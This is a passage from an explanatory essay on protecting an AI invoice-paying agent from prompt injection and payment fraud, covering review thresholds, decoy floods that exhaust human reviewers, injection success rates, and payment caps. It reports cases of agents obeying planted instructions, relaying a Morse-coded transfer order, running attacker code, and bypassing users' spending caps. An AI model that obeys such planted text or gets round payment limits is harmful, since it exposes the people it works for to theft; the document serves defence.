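At a threshold of 0.05%, the agent flags the first 500 documents. If the reviewer has time for only 100, they should be the 100 with new bank details. Each document left out would have saved $10 in expected losses for a $5 review, a net saving of $5. Any document that takes up the reviewer's time has to save at least that much more than its own cost. If λ is the net saving from the best review that there is no time for, the rule becomes

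p > (c + λ)/L

Here λ is $5, so the threshold doubles to 0.1%. The company can also use the calculation to check whether it has enough reviewers. The expected loss from the 400 unread documents is $4,000 a month, and reading them would cost $2,000, so in this example the company should pay for the extra time.

An attacker can raise the threshold deliberately. Suppose someone sends 980 harmless documents that look like fraudulent changes from unfamiliar senders. The first group grows to 1,000, and the reviewer can read only a tenth of it. A real attack in that group now has a 90% chance of going unread, and the reviewer has no time for the second group. Hiring more people may not help, because reading 2,000 documents costs $10,000, as much as one successful theft. If an attacker sends more than 2,000 convincing decoys for each real attempt, reviewing them one by one costs more than the theft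 it could prevent.

Attacks can also arrive in bursts. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public competition, with a $6,500 prize pool, to get money out of a live AI-run bank. Between March and August 2026, 4,371 attempts reached the agent, 4,272 of them in the week of March 6 to 12. If each review had cost $5, reviewing that week's attempts would have cost $21,360, more than three times the prize pool. A review team sized for the 99 attempts in the following months could not have kept up that week. An ordinary company should not expect the same volume, because these entrants were competing publicly for prize money.

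The most important protection is to keep unreviewed payments on hold. A flood of false alarms then causes delay instead of theft, much like the attacks described earlier that could force a classifier to abstain. Delay still does harm, however, and suppliers waiting for payment may press the company to relax its checks.

Grouping flags by source also helps. If 980 documents come from one sender, one phone call may settle all of them. The company can reserve some of the reviewer's time for each established supplier and some for a random audit, so that no single sender can use it all. It can also require suppliers to log in to submit new bank details, which prevents strangers from generating this kind of flag. A sudden rise in flags is evidence of an attack, so the system should alert someone before it raises the threshold.

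### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules for its models cover almost exactly this case with the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on the version of October 29, 2026. More generally, under the rules, a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully follow the rules.

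The rule for hidden instructions comes from what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, which determines which one the model should follow when two conflict. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text in attachments and tool results has no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions there as information. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with the one from a year later and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk.

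*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) takes a similar approach. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what to do based on the guidance of the people it is working for.

Under both companies' rules, the agent should not obey the sentence about skipping confirmation, because a supplier has no authority to switch off the company's checks. The attempt to do so is a good reason to raise a flag. The claim that the finance department has approved the change is also only information, which the agent can check with that department.

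The new account number is harder to handle because the agent's job is to act on much of what an invoice contains, including the amount and the due date. Even if the agent treats the invoice as information, it still has to decide which of these facts to believe. OpenAI's invoice example provides a rule for bank details, but a company would need its own rules for other facts, such as a higher price or a new delivery address.

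Mowshowitz also points out that users can now override the rule that OpenAI's models must control the side effects of their actions, whereas previously nobody could. A company could therefore tell its agent to act with fewer checks, which makes it more important that the agent can tell the company's instructions from a supplier's.

### How often hidden instructions work

Developers usually measure resistance to prompt injection by the share of attacks that succeed. Direct attacks come from the user, while indirect ones come from material the model reads, such as the invoice. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which show how much the setting and the number of attempts affect the success rate.

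| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | – | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | – | 3.77% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The same attack succeeded far more often with the graphical interface. Repeated attempts also helped, but less than they would have if each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, in which case eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some test scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts even without the safeguards. The result for 200 attempts is more relevant because an attacker who can send invoices every day can keep trying.

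Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, although it performed about as well as its predecessors against attacks on agents overall.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested a case close to the invoice. An agent had to refund a friend who had overpaid for dinner. The subject line of the friend's payment contained a claim that the recipient had to send a small sum to another account to release the money. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not send this sum in any of four runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that sent the money half the time would still avoid sending it in all four runs about 6% of the time. Runs in which the agent stopped to ask the user also counted as successes for the defence.

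A model can have a low attack success rate without being good at telling attacks from honest data. An agent that refused to pay any invoice would resist every attack, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models on ten cryptocurrency wallet tasks each, six of which contained planted instructions. One instruction demanded an extra fee on a currency exchange. Both models avoided the fee, but Opus 5.5 completed the exchange, while the smaller Haiku model refused the whole task.

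The same experiment shows that false facts can mislead models that ignore suspicious commands. Both models ignored a spoofed invoice with an attacker's address, but proposed a deposit to a fake bridge because it appeared in the documentation they were using. (A bridge is a service for moving funds between blockchains.) A simple list of approved addresses would have stopped the deposit, as would the researchers' solver-based guard. In a scripted version of the attack, two variants of a language-model judge let the deposit through. The researchers had told the models they were in a test environment, which may have made the models more cautious than usual.

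How well a model resists corrupt documents affects how much human review is worthwhile. If only a share s of corrupt documents would mislead the agent, the threshold for flagging a document becomes c/(sL). With s at 3.77%, the threshold rises from 0.05% to about 1.3%. With s at 57.1%, it is only 0.09%. An operator who assumed 3.77% when facing a persistent attacker would send far too few documents for review. Neither value of s applies to a polite notice with a false account number, because the notice contains no instruction for the model to resist.

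### Tired reviewers

Human review can fail even when the right documents reach a person. The AI Now Institute argues that people who work quickly or under time pressure cannot provide a meaningful check on an agent. It cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement, and "prompt fatigue", in which people stop reading approval requests because they see them constantly.

The argument accompanies an attack that the institute's Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to check unfamiliar code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code made the agents run the attacker's program on the user's machine, despite built-in safeguards. The demonstration is strong evidence about the agents, but it does not measure how often a tired reviewer would approve running such a program.

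If fatigue is a serious problem, sending fewer flags can catch more fraud. In the earlier table, the 500 documents above the 0.05% threshold contain an average of 1.8 corrupt ones, and the 100 with new bank details contain 1.4. If a reviewer catches half of the corrupt documents when reading 500 a month but 90% when reading 100, the longer list yields 0.9 catches a month and the shorter one 1.26. These catch rates are illustrative, but a company can measure its own by mixing a few fake notices into the flags and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

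TechRepublic recommends keeping human approval mandatory for payments. In the same example, approving all 10,000 documents at $5 each would cost $50,000 a month, while the expected loss with no review is $18,950. The reviewer would also spend almost the whole month approving honest invoices, the kind of work most likely to cause fatigue.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Another approach is to reduce the damage a corrupt document can cause. TechRepublic also recommends that ordinary software check each of an agent's actions against what the user has authorised. For invoices, the agent could read any document and prepare any payment, but the payment system would accept only approved accounts and amounts below a cap. A person would have to approve any new account.

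A check on a payment's recipient and amount does not depend on recognising the attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who first sent a digital token to a wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok, which gave Grok more permissions. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message containing an instruction to transfer money. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the bot sent the attacker about $150,000. A detector might not have looked for commands in Morse code, but the payment check would have worked the same way whatever form the command took.

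The same check covers honest errors. The paper also describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and it sent its entire holding, reportedly by mistake. Its operator valued the holding at about $450,000. A cap would have limited the loss without anyone having to decide whether the request was malicious.

The agent must not be able to change the limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A cap written into the agent's instructions is therefore much weaker than one the payment system enforces and the agent has no permission to edit.

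These limits also reduce the number of flags. Suppose that approved accounts and a cap ensure that the worst an invoice with an unusual amount can do is overpay a genuine supplier, and that recovering the money would cost about $200. L then falls from $10,000 to $200, and the threshold rises from 0.05% to 2.5%. The 400 documents with unusual amounts or wording, each with a 0.1% chance of corruption, are now below the threshold and no longer need review. Their combined expected loss falls from $4,000 a month to $80. The reviewer can spend the whole month on the 100 changes of bank details, where a mistake would still be expensive.

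The AI Now Institute doubts that restrictions can fully solve the problem, because models cannot reliably separate untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. That advice is easier to follow with an invoice agent than with a coding agent, because a company can list the accounts it pays, but a developer who asks an agent to examine unfamiliar software can't list in advance every command the work will require. The developer can instead run the agent on a disposable machine with no passwords and no network connection, so that an attacker who takes control of the agent finds little to steal. Someone still has to decide whether to trust the agent's report, because instructions hidden in the software may have influenced it.
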